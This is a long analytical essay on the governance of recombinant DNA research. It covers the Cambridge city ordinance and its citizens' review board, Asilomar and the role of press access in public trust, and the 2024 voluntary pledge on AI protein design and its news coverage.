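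Researchers bound by the rules were less pleased. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade experiments that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Some Harvard biologists went elsewhere for laboratory space. Walter Gilbert took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre. Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, admitted that many biologists felt handicapped and that he knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions. He thought that if sufficiently safe organisms did not exist, the rules were a reason to create them.

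Others objected to the principle. Sidney Udenfriend, director of the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology and a member of the NIH advisory committee, feared that letting non-scientists question recombinant DNA would open researchers up to "all kinds of things". *Who Decides Who Decides?*, a 1977 commentary in the Hastings Center's journal, raised the related worry that a university that gave up its exclusive right to decide on this research would very likely set a precedent. Some board members would have welcomed such a precedent. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) reports that Hayes suggested at a meeting that the new biohazards committee might also recommend city guidelines for cancer and radiation experiments.

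It is harder to tell what other residents thought, since nobody seems to have surveyed them systematically. Two councillors told Park and Thacher that many people in Cambridge were suspicious of the Harvard plan, and some wanted a ban. The suspicion persisted after the vote. In October 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen proposed a laboratory in East Cambridge, residents warned of "biological pollution" at a three-hour hearing (McKibben 1980, *City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans*). Scheffler quotes a former review board member who spoke there as "Mrs. Average Citizen" and said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". She had helped to approve university research under strict conditions, but evidently did not think that approval covered a factory.

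### Biogen, Somerville and the value of a settled rule

By then the city's biohazards committee had lost so many members that, according to its chair in 1979, no properly constituted committee existed. The council had also accidentally repealed the 1977 rules when it passed another ordinance in 1978. Scheffler writes that the city learned of the repeal from Biogen's letter of inquiry. Harvard and MIT were still bound by NIH rules, so the gap probably did little harm, but it suggests that no one was watching closely.

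Biogen helped the city replace its rules rather than quietly benefit from the gap in them. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council had revived the citizens' board to examine commercial production. The members found that many buildings near the site drained into wooden sewers more than a century old, which leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it, and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It would not accept a new public review of its permit every year, since the city could then close an expensive plant at any time. The council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

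Biogen's internal papers help explain its patience. Its American advisers wanted a laboratory close to Harvard or MIT. One executive acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places but preferred it because "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding towns were still uncertain.

The Genetics Institute, a company founded by Mark Ptashne, chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules. In a letter to Somerville, the company blamed the earlier safety fears on left-wing radicals and headline-seeking politicians, and Ptashne offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. Two hundred residents came to discuss the plan early in 1981 and were not reassured. One alderman asked how Somerville was supposed to feel if the subject had frightened the scientists themselves five years before. The company gave up on the site and went to Boston,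 where Mission Hill residents organised against it and the city passed its own ordinance. In 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

That summer a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president had to sample the drains. About a month earlier, nobody had come to oppose Biogen's application for a larger plant. Some people had changed their minds for financial reasons. Cambridge had been losing factories, and a 1980 state law had limited residential property taxes, so city leaders badly wanted commercial taxpayers. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled Vellucci telling him privately that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge.

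Other places copied the rules. Cambridge Day counts eight cities and two states, probably in the early years, and Scheffler counts ninety communities in Greater Boston by 2024. Communities passed many of the later ordinances because the industry asked for them. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, promoted a model ordinance based largely on the Cambridge one, and from 2009 it graded towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for laboratories. Lenders and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that it had approved a firm. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), the current chapter of the City of Cambridge's code, still requires strict conformity with the NIH guidelines.

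Scheffler argues persuasively that clear local rules helped these firms to settle, but he is less persuasive about how much they helped. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT whatever the rules were, and in California companies grew quickly while avoiding strict towns. Somerville is the best evidence for his view, because it was next door to Cambridge, had no rules and lost the company, though a politer letter might have helped to keep it.

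### Asilomar and Cambridge compared

One man chose the participants in each group. Berg made the final choice of scientists for Asilomar, looking for people who knew the research or its hazards. Sullivan picked the residents for the board and wanted people with nothing to gain from the research. The board's members later wrote, as nobody at Asilomar could have, that the fear of losing grants or researchers had never affected their deliberations.

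Both groups worked on a narrow question. Baltimore had kept weapons and commercial uses off the agenda at Asilomar, and the Cambridge board left the ethics of genetic engineering to others. But the board had months instead of days, and it heard from people who opposed the research outright.

Reporters had fuller access at Asilomar than in Cambridge, where the board closed some of its meetings to everybody. If press access mattered most, the scientists at Asilomar should have gained more public legitimacy. But in Cambridge, people who would live near the laboratories made a decision, and councillors whom residents could remove at the next election then voted.

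Elected politicians turned the board's advice into a law with fines, whereas an NIH committee made up mostly of scientists had turned the Asilomar conference's principles into conditions for grants.

One objection is that the process produced rules much like NIH's, seven months after NIH had written them. The board relied on the containment levels that had grown out of Asilomar. Goodell's 1979 critique, as Leber summarises it, added that citizens' committees were nothing new in Cambridge, that this one lacked technical expertise, and that the same scientists dominated the argument with the same points as before.

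The seven-month pause held up less research than its length suggests. Harvard had no P3 laboratory to use, and MIT's had been ready only since late December, so the pause kept finished P3 rooms idle for about six weeks. The lasting restrictions probably hindered researchers more, as Baltimore's letter and Gilbert's trip to Porton Down indicate.

Krimsky answered that the outcome mattered less than the discovery of another way to decide. His argument has some merit. If the parents at the school in the first section had joined the governors, heard the evidence and voted for half past seven themselves, their children would still get up just as early, but the parents would have a much better reason to accept the hour. Wald could lose in Cambridge and still praise the people who had ruled against him. The signers of the open letter to Asilomar had refused the scientists that kind of acceptance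 before the conference ended.

The argument works only if the residents were free to reach a different answer. Park and Thacher doubted that any representative committee under worldwide scrutiny could have departed far from a moderate position. But the board did keep the most dangerous class of experiments out of Cambridge when NIH would have allowed them, and a Nobel laureate at MIT wrote to his provost in annoyance about the decision.

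## Did press access win public trust? Coverage counts, polls and arguments

In a 2004 article for the Nobel Prize website, Paul Berg wrote that the public's trust was "undeniably increased" because more than 10 per cent of the participants at Asilomar came from the news media. The biochemist Larry Moran reprinted long extracts on his blog, in Sandwalk's *Nobel Laureate* (2007). The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* teaches the broader claim that scientists earned the public's trust by stepping back from the experiments. It supports this claim by quoting Berg's article, which is the conference organiser's own account.

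For Berg to be right, reporters had to see the scientists quarrel and report it fairly, and readers had to see the reports and trust the scientists more as a result. The reporters did see the quarrels and seem to have reported them fairly. Berg wrote that they widely chronicled the bickering and "bitter accusations". That describes Michael Rogers's June 1975 article well, but it overstates how much the surviving coverage from that spring reported the quarrels. It is much harder to find out how many people read the coverage or what they thought of the scientists afterwards.

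The first reason Berg listed for the trust, however, was that the scientists who raised the alarm had the most to lose from it. In a later essay for *Nature*, Berg again stressed that the warning had come from scientists and not from journalists or politicians. The effect of press access is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the warning. *The Washington Post* endorsed scientific self-rule in July 1974, seven months before any reporter attended the conference, so at least some of the goodwill came from the warning alone.

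### Two articles in 1975

The most useful count for the year of the conference is in Peterson's (1996) master's thesis in journalism, *Biotechnology in the Public Eye, 1973-1994*. (Susan Peterson is not the author of the university case study of Asilomar.) She searched a periodicals index for every article on biotechnology in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* from 1973 to 1994 and found 117. She then counted the assertions in each article, meaning its claims, arguments or main points, whether attributed to someone or not. She coded each assertion as beneficial, detrimental, balanced or explanatory. To test the method, two coders coded the same 35 articles and agreed at least 80 per cent of the time on every question they compared.

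Her figures for 1974 to 1980 are below. The last column combines balanced and explanatory assertions.

| Year | Articles | Assertions | Beneficial | Detrimental | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 | 6 | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| 1975 | 2 | 17 | 17% | 29% | 54% |
| 1976 | 7 | 62 | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| 1977 | 7 | 79 | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| 1978 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1979 | 3 | 19 | 53% | 10% | 37% |
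| 1980 | 15 | 111 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The three magazines, which Peterson chose partly for their large circulations, published two articles on recombinant DNA between them in 1975. *Time* published neither, although two years later it accused newspapers of erupting with scare headlines after the conference. Someone who relied on one of these magazines for news could easily have read nothing about the subject that year.

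One of the two articles appeared on 10 March, eleven days after the conference ended. It opened with the question of whether scientists "have the right to create new organisms that are potential health hazards". This is close to a question about legitimacy, since it concerns what scientists may decide for everyone else, and it does not suggest that the conference had settled the matter.

The tone became less alarming, with detrimental assertions falling from 83 per cent in 1974 to 29 per cent in 1975, but the samples are too small for this to be good evidence for Berg. The 1974 figure comes from six assertions in a single article about the moratorium, five of them detrimental. The 1975 figure comes from only seventeen, so one *Newsweek* writer with a different view could have reversed the trend.

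Peterson also measured tone towards the technology, not towards the scientists. An article could quote five people on the dangers of a new bacterium and leave readers with great respect for the biologists who had warned them, or list cures for diabetes and cancer while making the researchers look greedy. Counting benefits and dangers does not capture how an article portrays the scientists, so even a large sample would not have shown her whether readers trusted them.

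### How the critics left the news

Nancy Pfund and Laura Hofstadter (1981), in *Biomedical Innovation and the Press*, examined many more publications. According to Susan Peterson, their sample was seven newspapers, ten magazines and six scientific or medical periodicals, whose coverage of recombinant DNA they followed from 1976 to early 1980. Six of the seven newspapers and five of the six periodicals had sent reporters to Asilomar. Because the study begins the year after the conference, it missed the chance to use this well-suited sample to find out what those reporters had made of it.

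Pfund and Hofstadter found that coverage relied heavily on the views of industry. Reporters most readily quoted investors, company chairmen and scientists with companies. From late 1976 to mid-1977, when the dispute was at its height, the coverage also regularly included dissenting experts and laypeople, but by late 1977 it no longer did so regularly.

In *How to Kill a Controversy* (1986), Rae Goodell, the MIT scholar in whom Alfred Vellucci had confided about his use of Frankenstein, tried to explain the change. She worked from the documents, interview transcripts and press cuttings in MIT's archive on the dispute, not from a fixed sample. She divided the story into three periods: the safety controversy grew from about 1974 to 1977, it faded from about 1977 to 1979, and attention then moved to the new genetic engineering industry. She found that direct quotations from critical scientists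 or environmentalists had become rare by the end of 1977.

Berg's account would suggest that the critics faded because the public had come to trust the biologists, but Goodell attributed much of the decline in criticism to lobbying. Congress was considering bills that would have created panels made up mainly of non-scientists or let towns set stricter rules than the federal ones, and many scientists organised against the bills. Some who had worried about safety changed their minds, and leading scientists began telling reporters that there was nothing left to debate.

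The remaining critics also faced pressure. In January 1978 an editorial in *Science* warned that a scientist who supplied a pretext for restrictive legislation could expect the ill will of colleagues. Representative Richard Ottinger, who sympathised with the critics, took up this warning in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, observing that scientists who urged constraints might be alienated from the mainstream. The new evidence on safety may well have persuaded many former critics, but newspaper readers could not have known how many had been persuaded and how many had simply stopped speaking out. The calmer coverage after 1977 is therefore poor evidence of trust.

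*Biotechnology and the American Media* (Nisbet and Lewenstein, 2002) is a quantitative study of coverage in *The New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999. In *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, Nisbet and Huge (2006) cite it and another study as finding that early American coverage of biotechnology was fairly sparse and positive. They think this helped to produce favourable policies in the 1980s, and say negative attention arrived in the late 1990s. People in Cambridge would not have called the coverage in the summer of 1976 sparse and positive, but one contentious year has little effect on a pattern measured over three decades.

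Nisbet and Huge also suggest why the peaks came when they did. In their model, reporters pay little attention when officials make decisions in administrative arenas, such as agencies and scientific advisory boards, where a few participants argue in technical terms and decisions change slowly. Coverage increases in openly political arenas, such as Congress, where many more people can take part and there is more conflict. They developed this model for genetically modified crops, using articles published in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004.

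The model fits the earlier dispute fairly well. Asilomar and the NIH committee were administrative arenas that gave the press unusually good access, and Peterson found two articles in 1975. In 1976 and 1977, city councils, state legislatures and Congress took up the subject, and she found seven articles in each year. The numbers are small, and news of the guidelines would have produced some articles anyway. Still, giving outsiders a part in the decision probably brought more coverage than letting reporters watch scientists make it.

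By 1980 the newsweeklies were writing about the subject often, but that year's fifteen articles were mainly about medicine and money and had little to do with safety. In June the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent new forms of life. In October three researchers won a Nobel Prize for work on genes, and news came that a doctor in Los Angeles had tried genetic engineering on human patients.

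### Polls that came too late

To test Berg's claim, a pollster would have needed to ask people shortly before February 1975 whether they trusted biologists to set the rules for their own experiments. The pollster would then have needed to ask the same people again a few months later, and also ask whether they had read about the conference. People who read science stories probably trust scientists more than average already, so a pollster who asked only once, after the conference, might credit reporters with trust that their readers had held for years.

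Berg cited no such poll, and neither did Moran, who was sure of nearly the opposite. Moran wrote on Sandwalk that by 1980 scientists knew recombinant DNA was harmless, but "the public was scared" and determined to ignore the evidence. He added that, on a cynical view, trust in science had declined in the 1970s because scientists seemed to be pushing ahead with research that could destroy the world. The two biologists broadly agreed about the science but contradicted each other about public opinion, where both relied on their impressions.

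National surveys on genetic engineering came later. In the 1980s the polling firm Louis Harris questioned a national sample for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Richard Godown, writing from the industry's side in *Public, Industry Agree on Biotech*, reported that nearly half of American adults described themselves as very interested in, concerned about or knowledgeable about science and technology. He took the survey's main message to be that "knowledge dispels concern". A single survey cannot establish that, because people who already like a technology may be more inclined to read about it. Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King knew a great deal about recombinant DNA and were still concerned about it.

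Susan Peterson reports a telephone survey by the Wirthlin Group from March 1994 that gives firmer numbers on a narrower subject. Of 1,036 adults, 44 per cent favoured genetically engineered foods (14 per cent strongly) and 47 per cent opposed them (22 per cent strongly). The question was about food, and it was asked nineteen years after Asilomar, shortly before the first genetically engineered tomato went on sale. Some respondents may have opposed these foods but still trusted biologists to run their own laboratories.

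None of these figures can isolate the effect of the conference, let alone of the reporters. The closest test is to compare places whose local paper sent a reporter to Asilomar with places whose paper did not. The *Boston Globe* sent one, yet greater Boston had the fiercest dispute in the country over recombinant DNA research, the opposite of what one would expect if coverage built trust. This does not show that the coverage did harm, because Boston also had the laboratories and many of the critics, while a town with no such research had nothing to protest about.

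General theories about how news affects opinion also give Berg's argument little support. *Media Coverage and Public Opinion on Scientific Controversies* (1981), by the sociologist Allan Mazur, argued from other technical disputes that the amount of coverage can matter as much as its content. People take seriously any suggestion that a technology may be risky, so a public dispute between experts tends to help the opponents even when the reporting is balanced. If Mazur was right, fair and detailed accounts of the quarrels at Asilomar would have made readers more wary of recombinant DNA, and the scientists were lucky that the newsweeklies ran only two articles.

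*News coverage of biotechnology debates (2003)* argues that the media probably influence opinion more on science than on other subjects, because most people have few other sources of expert information. That would strengthen whatever effect the Asilomar stories had, but we still don't know whether they raised or lowered trust. People can also be wary of a technology and still trust those who warned about it.

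### Reporters as stand-ins for the public

The case for press access does not have to rest on opinion figures. One can argue instead that the reporters represented the public. Two hundred million Americans could not fit into a chapel, and sixteen people whose job was to tell everyone else what had happened were a reasonable substitute. The organisers came to use this argument themselves. According to Goodell, they had hesitated to invite the press but later pointed to its presence as "public participation". (Her account also gives some support to GMWatch's version, in which the organisers did not plan to admit reporters from the start.)

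There is something to be said for press access. Dworkin, who found the procedure at Asilomar almost unbelievable, credited the organisers with inviting both the press and their opponents, and with risking their colleagues' anger by letting outsiders see how scientists argued. He doubted that any of the organisers had benefited from this. A closed meeting could have produced the same rules, but outsiders would not have known that five scientists voted against them.

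But a representative normally has some power to act for the people represented. The reporters had no vote, and under the filing rule they could not tell their readers what was under discussion until the scientists had finished voting. The organisers had invited them, so nobody outside had chosen them. Newspaper readers in Cambridge who disliked how Robert Cooke of the *Globe* represented them could have cancelled their subscriptions, but they could not vote him out as they could a city councillor.

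Reporters also depend on the people they write about. In research reviewed by Susan Peterson, Sharon Dunwoody concluded that science journalists rely heavily on their sources and do not want to alienate them by going to dissidents. An older study by Walter Gieber and Walter Johnson found that reporters who covered a city hall had become its "unwitting adjuncts". Both sides wanted the news to come out smoothly, and they gradually came to agree on what counted as news. The best of the Asilomar reporters were more independent, as Rogers's description of Stanley Cohen hiding behind his hat suggests. Even so, a public that had to rely on stand-ins would have wanted at least a few who would not soon need the same biologists as sources again.

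Senator Edward Kennedy evidently did not accept that the reporters had made the conference public. He complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by J. Benjamin Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha, cites the remark as evidence that the public and policymakers met the conference with scepticism. Reporters from Kennedy's home-town newspaper and fifteen other outlets had attended, so the meeting was not literally private. Kennedy presumably meant that nobody outside science had shared in the decision, and admitting more reporters could not have changed that.

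### The laws that Congress did not pass

Berg's best evidence is that Congress passed no restrictive law. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) conceded that scientists had often been criticized for taking the lead on matters of public concern, and that many had grown impatient with the long public debates. But they argued that the effort to inform people had encouraged responsible discussion, which produced a consensus for the measured approach many scientists wanted. Instead of a law, officials adopted guidelines that were strict at first and that they could relax as evidence accumulated, so by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching the technique.

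This is a serious argument because laws are slow to change, and a statute written amid the fears of 1976 might well have outlasted them. Officials who had thought the scientists dishonest would hardly have let NIH, which paid for much of the research, adjust the rules as it went along.

Victor McElheny drew the opposite lesson from the same years. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Asilomar as a poor model for the interaction of science and society*, he pointed to the hearings that followed in city councils, the California and New York legislatures, and Congress. The scientists' very public experiment in self-regulation, he said, "wasn't keeping the wolf from the door". McElheny had attended the conference for one of the most influential newspapers in the country, so he was as likely as anyone to have noticed if press access had made the public content to leave matters to the scientists.

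Berg wrote in 2004 that attempts to prohibit the research or reverse the recommendations never gained enough support to succeed. McElheny's fuller account, in Xconomy, suggests that biologists only narrowly escaped restrictive legislation. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 only after furious lobbying by Norton Zinder and other biologists. For some time it looked as if Congress would create a commission for biology like the ones that regulated atomic energy. Kennedy sponsored that legislation, which died in a House committee partly because the committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee drafting it disliked each other.

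Neither a feud between two congressmen nor a lobbying campaign is a sign of public trust. Berg and Maxine Singer may still be right that the scientists' openness in 1974 and 1975 gave the lobbyists a better hearing, since Zinder could say that he had helped to call the moratorium. If so, his part in that warning helped him more than the presence of reporters at Asilomar did.

McElheny did think that biologists eventually won recognition from local, state and federal officials for having behaved responsibly, though it "took some years". By then laboratories had gained a great deal of experience and the feared dangers had not appeared. Berg and Singer counted millions of experiments in twenty years without a documented hazard to public health. Politicians had also realised that biotechnology was a valuable industry which Japan might take over if America faltered. Either the safety record or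 the industry's value would explain why officials relaxed, even if no journalist had attended Asilomar.

### Foxes and chickens

Sheldon Krimsky's complaint that the guest list drew on too few fields also applies to the coverage. Reporters quote people they have met, and a year after the conference Tabitha Powledge was still finding her experts among its participants. A wider guest list would have given reporters other people to call. The strongest reply is Krimsky's own concession that the organisers might have lost control of the issues if they had opened up the process. They had three and a half days, and the conference might have ended without any safety rules if it had also taken on weapons, ecology and the ethics of altering people.

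Dworkin was more concerned with how the absences affected the vote. Policy experts were outnumbered about thirty-five to one, and he thought there appeared to be consensus "only because the dissenters stayed away". He speculated that they had done so on purpose. If they had come and lost, their presence would have given moral weight to a statement they opposed, and by staying away they kept the right to keep criticising it.

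This may be true of some of the dissenters, but the organisers reportedly turned down the substitute Jonathan Beckwith wanted to send, so the dissenters may have had less choice than Dworkin supposed. Reporters could have corrected the impression of agreement by giving the open letter from Science for the People as much space as the vote, but few if any seem to have done so.

Dworkin thought the basic failing of such a meeting was that it had no power to bind anyone. His lesser objection, which bears more directly on trust, was that scientists who write the rules for scientists invite comparison with foxes guarding a chicken coop. Anyone could accuse them of bad faith and no one could disprove it, he argued, and a body deciding such controversial questions could not function under a criticism it was unable to answer. He did not make the accusation himself.

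Press access is the natural answer to Dworkin's objection. If scientists who regulate themselves let sixteen reporters watch, outsiders have some reason to believe them when they say they didn't put their own interests first. This would have been a good answer at Asilomar if the reporters hadn't missed Stanford's patent application. Observers can check how people argue much more easily than what they own. A rule requiring participants to declare their financial interests would have done more to meet the objection than another twenty reporters.

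One can also reply that his test would disqualify almost everyone. Vellucci was seeking votes when he challenged Harvard, and councillors in the 1980s wanted tax revenue from biotechnology companies. Dworkin would probably have agreed, since he did not think existing legal institutions could cope with science either. But voters knew Vellucci wanted their votes and could take that into account.

### Acquiescence and later distrust

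In *Taking responsibility*, written for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) makes the most sweeping case against Asilomar. He accepts that scientists who govern themselves may secure public acquiescence and keep their autonomy in the short run, but argues that the approach has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". On this view, Berg mistook a lack of objection for trust. People who do not object to a decision may approve of it, may not have heard of it, or may think objecting is useless, and only those who approve will stay loyal when something goes wrong.

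The scientists at Asilomar considered the escape of microbes from laboratories but set aside the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they did not think they could reliably assess it. Companies later planted genetically modified crops in open fields, and opponents in many countries tore up trial plots, boycotted the food and restricted imports. The 2015 essay in Issues in Science and Technology presents this long conflict as the public reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed. It also points to the additions that scientists later had to make to self-rule, such as public-interest members on the NIH advisory committee and money for ethics research in the Human Genome Project. James Watson, the project's first director, said that delay in setting up an ethics programme might have been used as evidence that he was "a closet eugenicist".

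Berg and Singer had already answered part of this, writing that the organisers deliberately left out ethics and law because time was short and the applications were too speculative to discuss usefully. Their explanation is reasonable for human genetic engineering in 1975, but less convincing for industrial production, because the organisers themselves expected the greatest hazards there.

The geography of the later distrust is a bigger problem for Hurlbut. If self-rule at Asilomar had produced it, we would expect the strongest reaction in the United States, where the conference took place and most of the reporters worked. Yet Nisbet and Huge found that plant biotechnology had stayed much less controversial there than in the rest of the world. In September 2000, tests commissioned by an environmental campaigner found StarLink, a genetically modified maize that regulators had approved only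 for animals, in taco shells. Food companies recalled millions of boxes. Coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record, though it was modest compared with coverage of other food and science stories, and polls indicated that Americans remained largely unconcerned.

Hurlbut could answer that this lack of concern is the acquiescence he was describing. In December, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of the contamination since as early as 1997. For three years, Americans who ate StarLink had no reason to complain because they had not been told about it.

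## Reporters' access to AI biodesign pledges and meetings, 2023–2025

In March 2024 biologists again published voluntary limits on their own work, this time on using AI to design proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, whose order largely determines how the chain folds and what the protein does. A researcher who wants a protein that blocks a virus can use one AI model to generate a shape that fits the virus and a second to generate a chain that should fold into that shape. The researcher then orders DNA that encodes the chain and puts it into cells, which make the protein. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, a feature in the journal *EMBO Reports*, names two such models, RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, among the tools of David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington.

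Someone could in principle use the same steps to make a toxin. In *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024), an editorial in *Science*, Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church warned that the technology could be misused. They proposed keeping records of all synthetic DNA in repositories, to be searched only in an emergency. Investigators could then presumably trace a dangerous protein to whoever ordered its gene.

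The scientists at Asilomar mostly feared accidents, and containment was a sensible safeguard against them. Containment does little to stop someone who orders a dangerous gene on purpose, so the protein designers looked to the companies that make DNA, many of which screen orders for sequences from known hazards. A designed protein does no harm until somebody makes it, and the DNA order is probably the last step an outsider would notice.

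### A day in Seattle

The protein design pledge grew out of a meeting that Baker's Institute for Protein Design held in Seattle on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, participants included academics from around the world and people from industry, philanthropy and government, including the White House science office. Experts in cybersecurity, DNA screening and emergency response also took part. The institute's later page, *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, also mentions ethicists and science publishers.

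Neither account mentions a reporter. The publishers' presence doesn't show that journalists attended, since a journal publisher has an interest in rules about dangerous research and would not normally report on a meeting for the public. It is unknown whether the institute invited any journalists or restricted what participants could say afterwards. The two accounts name no trade union, patients' organisation or campaign group, although the institute quoted President Biden's call, made a few days after the meeting, for an effort that included civil society.

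The institute's report describes no disagreement at the Seattle meeting. According to the report, the group discussed the potential of protein design and how to encourage innovation while minimising risk, which almost nobody would oppose. It seems more likely that there were arguments nobody published than that everyone agreed. The participants ranged from designers of new proteins to specialists in stopping dangerous ones, and the molecular biologists at Asilomar, who had more in common, had argued for most of a week.

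Drafting took another four and a half months. The institute had mentioned one possible commitment, a duty to report worrying research practices, and promised to share the guidelines once they were ready. It did, but the finished text doesn't show which stricter proposals the drafters considered and dropped. At Asilomar, the reporters had watched the virologists replace one set of recommendations with another overnight.

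The case for privacy is stronger here than it was in 1975. People discussing how protein design could be misused may have to discuss which toxins would get past a screening company, and a newspaper article about that could help someone who wants to cause harm. This risk would justify closing some sessions, but not keeping quiet about how strict the pledges should be or who should check them, which are the arguments outsiders would most want to hear.

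### What the signatories promised

The pledge *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* is dated 8 March 2024. Its signatories were much more optimistic than those of the 1974 moratorium letter, stating that the benefits of current AI for protein design "far outweigh the potential for harm".

According to UW Medicine's press release, *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, the signatories promise to refrain from research "likely to cause overall harm" or enable misuse of their technologies. They support screening synthetic DNA for hazardous sequences and working with governments and the public. They will do their research openly and limit access to AI systems only where these present "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that they promised to review the commitments regularly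 and develop new ones.

Most of the pledge would be hard to check. The 1974 letter named two types of experiment, so a visitor to a laboratory could find out whether anyone was doing them. The pledge leaves each signatory to judge whether a project is likely to do more harm than good, so a scientist who misjudged badly could still sincerely claim to have kept it. DNA screening is the exception, because a laboratory's orders leave records that an auditor could use to check whether suppliers screened those orders.

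The promise to work with the public is also vague. It could mean a citizens' board like the one in Cambridge, or a lecture followed by questions. The signatories spoke for themselves, and according to the release, their institutions had not necessarily endorsed the statement.

The number of signatories rose quickly. *The New York Times* counted more than 90, the university more than 100 from over 20 countries, and The Decoder 131. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), a message to users of the protein design software Rosetta, reported 154 signatories by 15 March. The institute later gave a figure of over 170, so roughly nine-tenths of the signatures came in the first week.

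When scientists voted at Asilomar, observers could count the dissenters, and Fredrickson could later name them. The pledge lists only signatories, so nobody can tell from it how many protein designers read it and refused, or why. Those who didn't sign may have thought it too weak or unnecessary, or may never have received it.

### The launch in the news

According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, the scientists announced the pledge in Boston at Winter RosettaCon, a meeting of researchers who work with Rosetta. The *Times* and *Nature* both covered it the same day. Baker had probably talked to reporters in advance, which would also explain why the *Times* reported fewer signatories than the press release did. If so, the arrangement resembled a journal embargo, and reporters saw only the finished pledge.

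At least eight outlets covered the launch in the first week or so. The *Times* story was the most influential, since three of the other seven copied or rewrote it. Slashdot's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort To Prevent AI Bioweapons* (2024) reproduces a long extract under the newspaper's headline. The university's press release had a much blander title about responsible AI development, without the word "bioweapons".

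The story was calmer than its headline. According to the story, the agreement did not try to suppress AI technologies, and the biologists wanted to regulate the use of equipment that makes new genetic material. Baker explained why that equipment mattered. The *Times* at least described what the signatories wanted more carefully than the "ban" headlines of July 1974 had.

Dunya News, a Pakistani news site, ran a version titled *90 scientists sign letter aimed at preventing AI bioweapons*, which keeps the original opening. It began with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had told Congress in 2023 that AI could soon help unskilled people carry out large biological attacks. It then turned to some alarmed senators, and after them to the protein designers. This was a reasonable way to interest general readers, few of whom had heard of protein design.

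Mezha.Media's *More than 90 leading scientists want to reduce the risk* (2024), a rewrite on a Ukrainian technology site, mistakenly stated that the scientists had acted in response to Amodei's concerns. The *Times* article opened with his warning and their agreement but did not say that one led to the other, and the university traced the pledge to the Seattle meeting without mentioning him. Amodei's testimony may have influenced some of the signatories, but the rewrite treated the order of the *Times* introduction as cause and effect. A reporter who had attended the Seattle meeting could have described how the pledge began.

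*Nature* also ran a headline about weapons, *Could AI-designed proteins be weaponized?*, over Callaway's (2024) report on researchers who hoped to prevent both misuse and burdensome government regulation. According to *Considering the risks, opportunities posed by AI in natural sciences research*, from Academica's digest for universities, Callaway concluded that natural scientists could not ensure safe and ethical use on their own.

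The wish to avoid regulation had a precedent in 1974, when David Baltimore told a group at MIT that the coming Asilomar conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too constricting. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, quote him as evidence that self-regulation was the purpose from the start. Readers who know that a pledge may help prevent a law have good reason to ask how strict the pledge is. *Nature*'s readers at least learned of that motive on the first day.

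Baker was the main voice in the coverage. He spoke to the *Times* and *Nature*, and GeekWire quoted him. Two other articles, one in The Decoder and the other DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules for AI protein design* (2024), relied heavily on the text of the pledge. GeekWire noted that the early signatories did not include researchers at Google DeepMind, which had used its AlphaFold program to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and it printed a statement from Google about the company's own principles. This was the closest the launch coverage came to showing dissent, though Google may simply have preferred its own rules.

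### After the first week

*Nature* printed Callaway's story on 21 March, and the *EMBO Reports* feature followed on 26 March. After the number of signatories passed 150, the education company DeepLearning.AI published a comment, *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research*. It described the commitments as "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions" and suggested that they might reassure the public and forestall onerous regulation. The comment was more critical than most of the launch coverage, but it appeared in a newsletter for people who already followed AI.

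In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), policy specialists at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and elsewhere made a fuller case for going beyond promises, calling for governments to require evaluations of advanced biological models. They cited Baker and Church to show that the people building the models recognised the danger. Cambridge residents had similarly taken the moratorium as a sign in 1976 that there was something to worry about.

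Rosetta Commons, the consortium behind the software, followed the pledge with a roundtable in Washington in August 2024, a workshop in Copenhagen that November, and a survey of its members (Rosetta Commons, 2025). Its *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (2024), a publicly available comment to the US AI Safety Institute, drew on all three. In January 2025 the consortium and several partners restated their support for the pledge at an event where scientists and policymakers mingled, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025).

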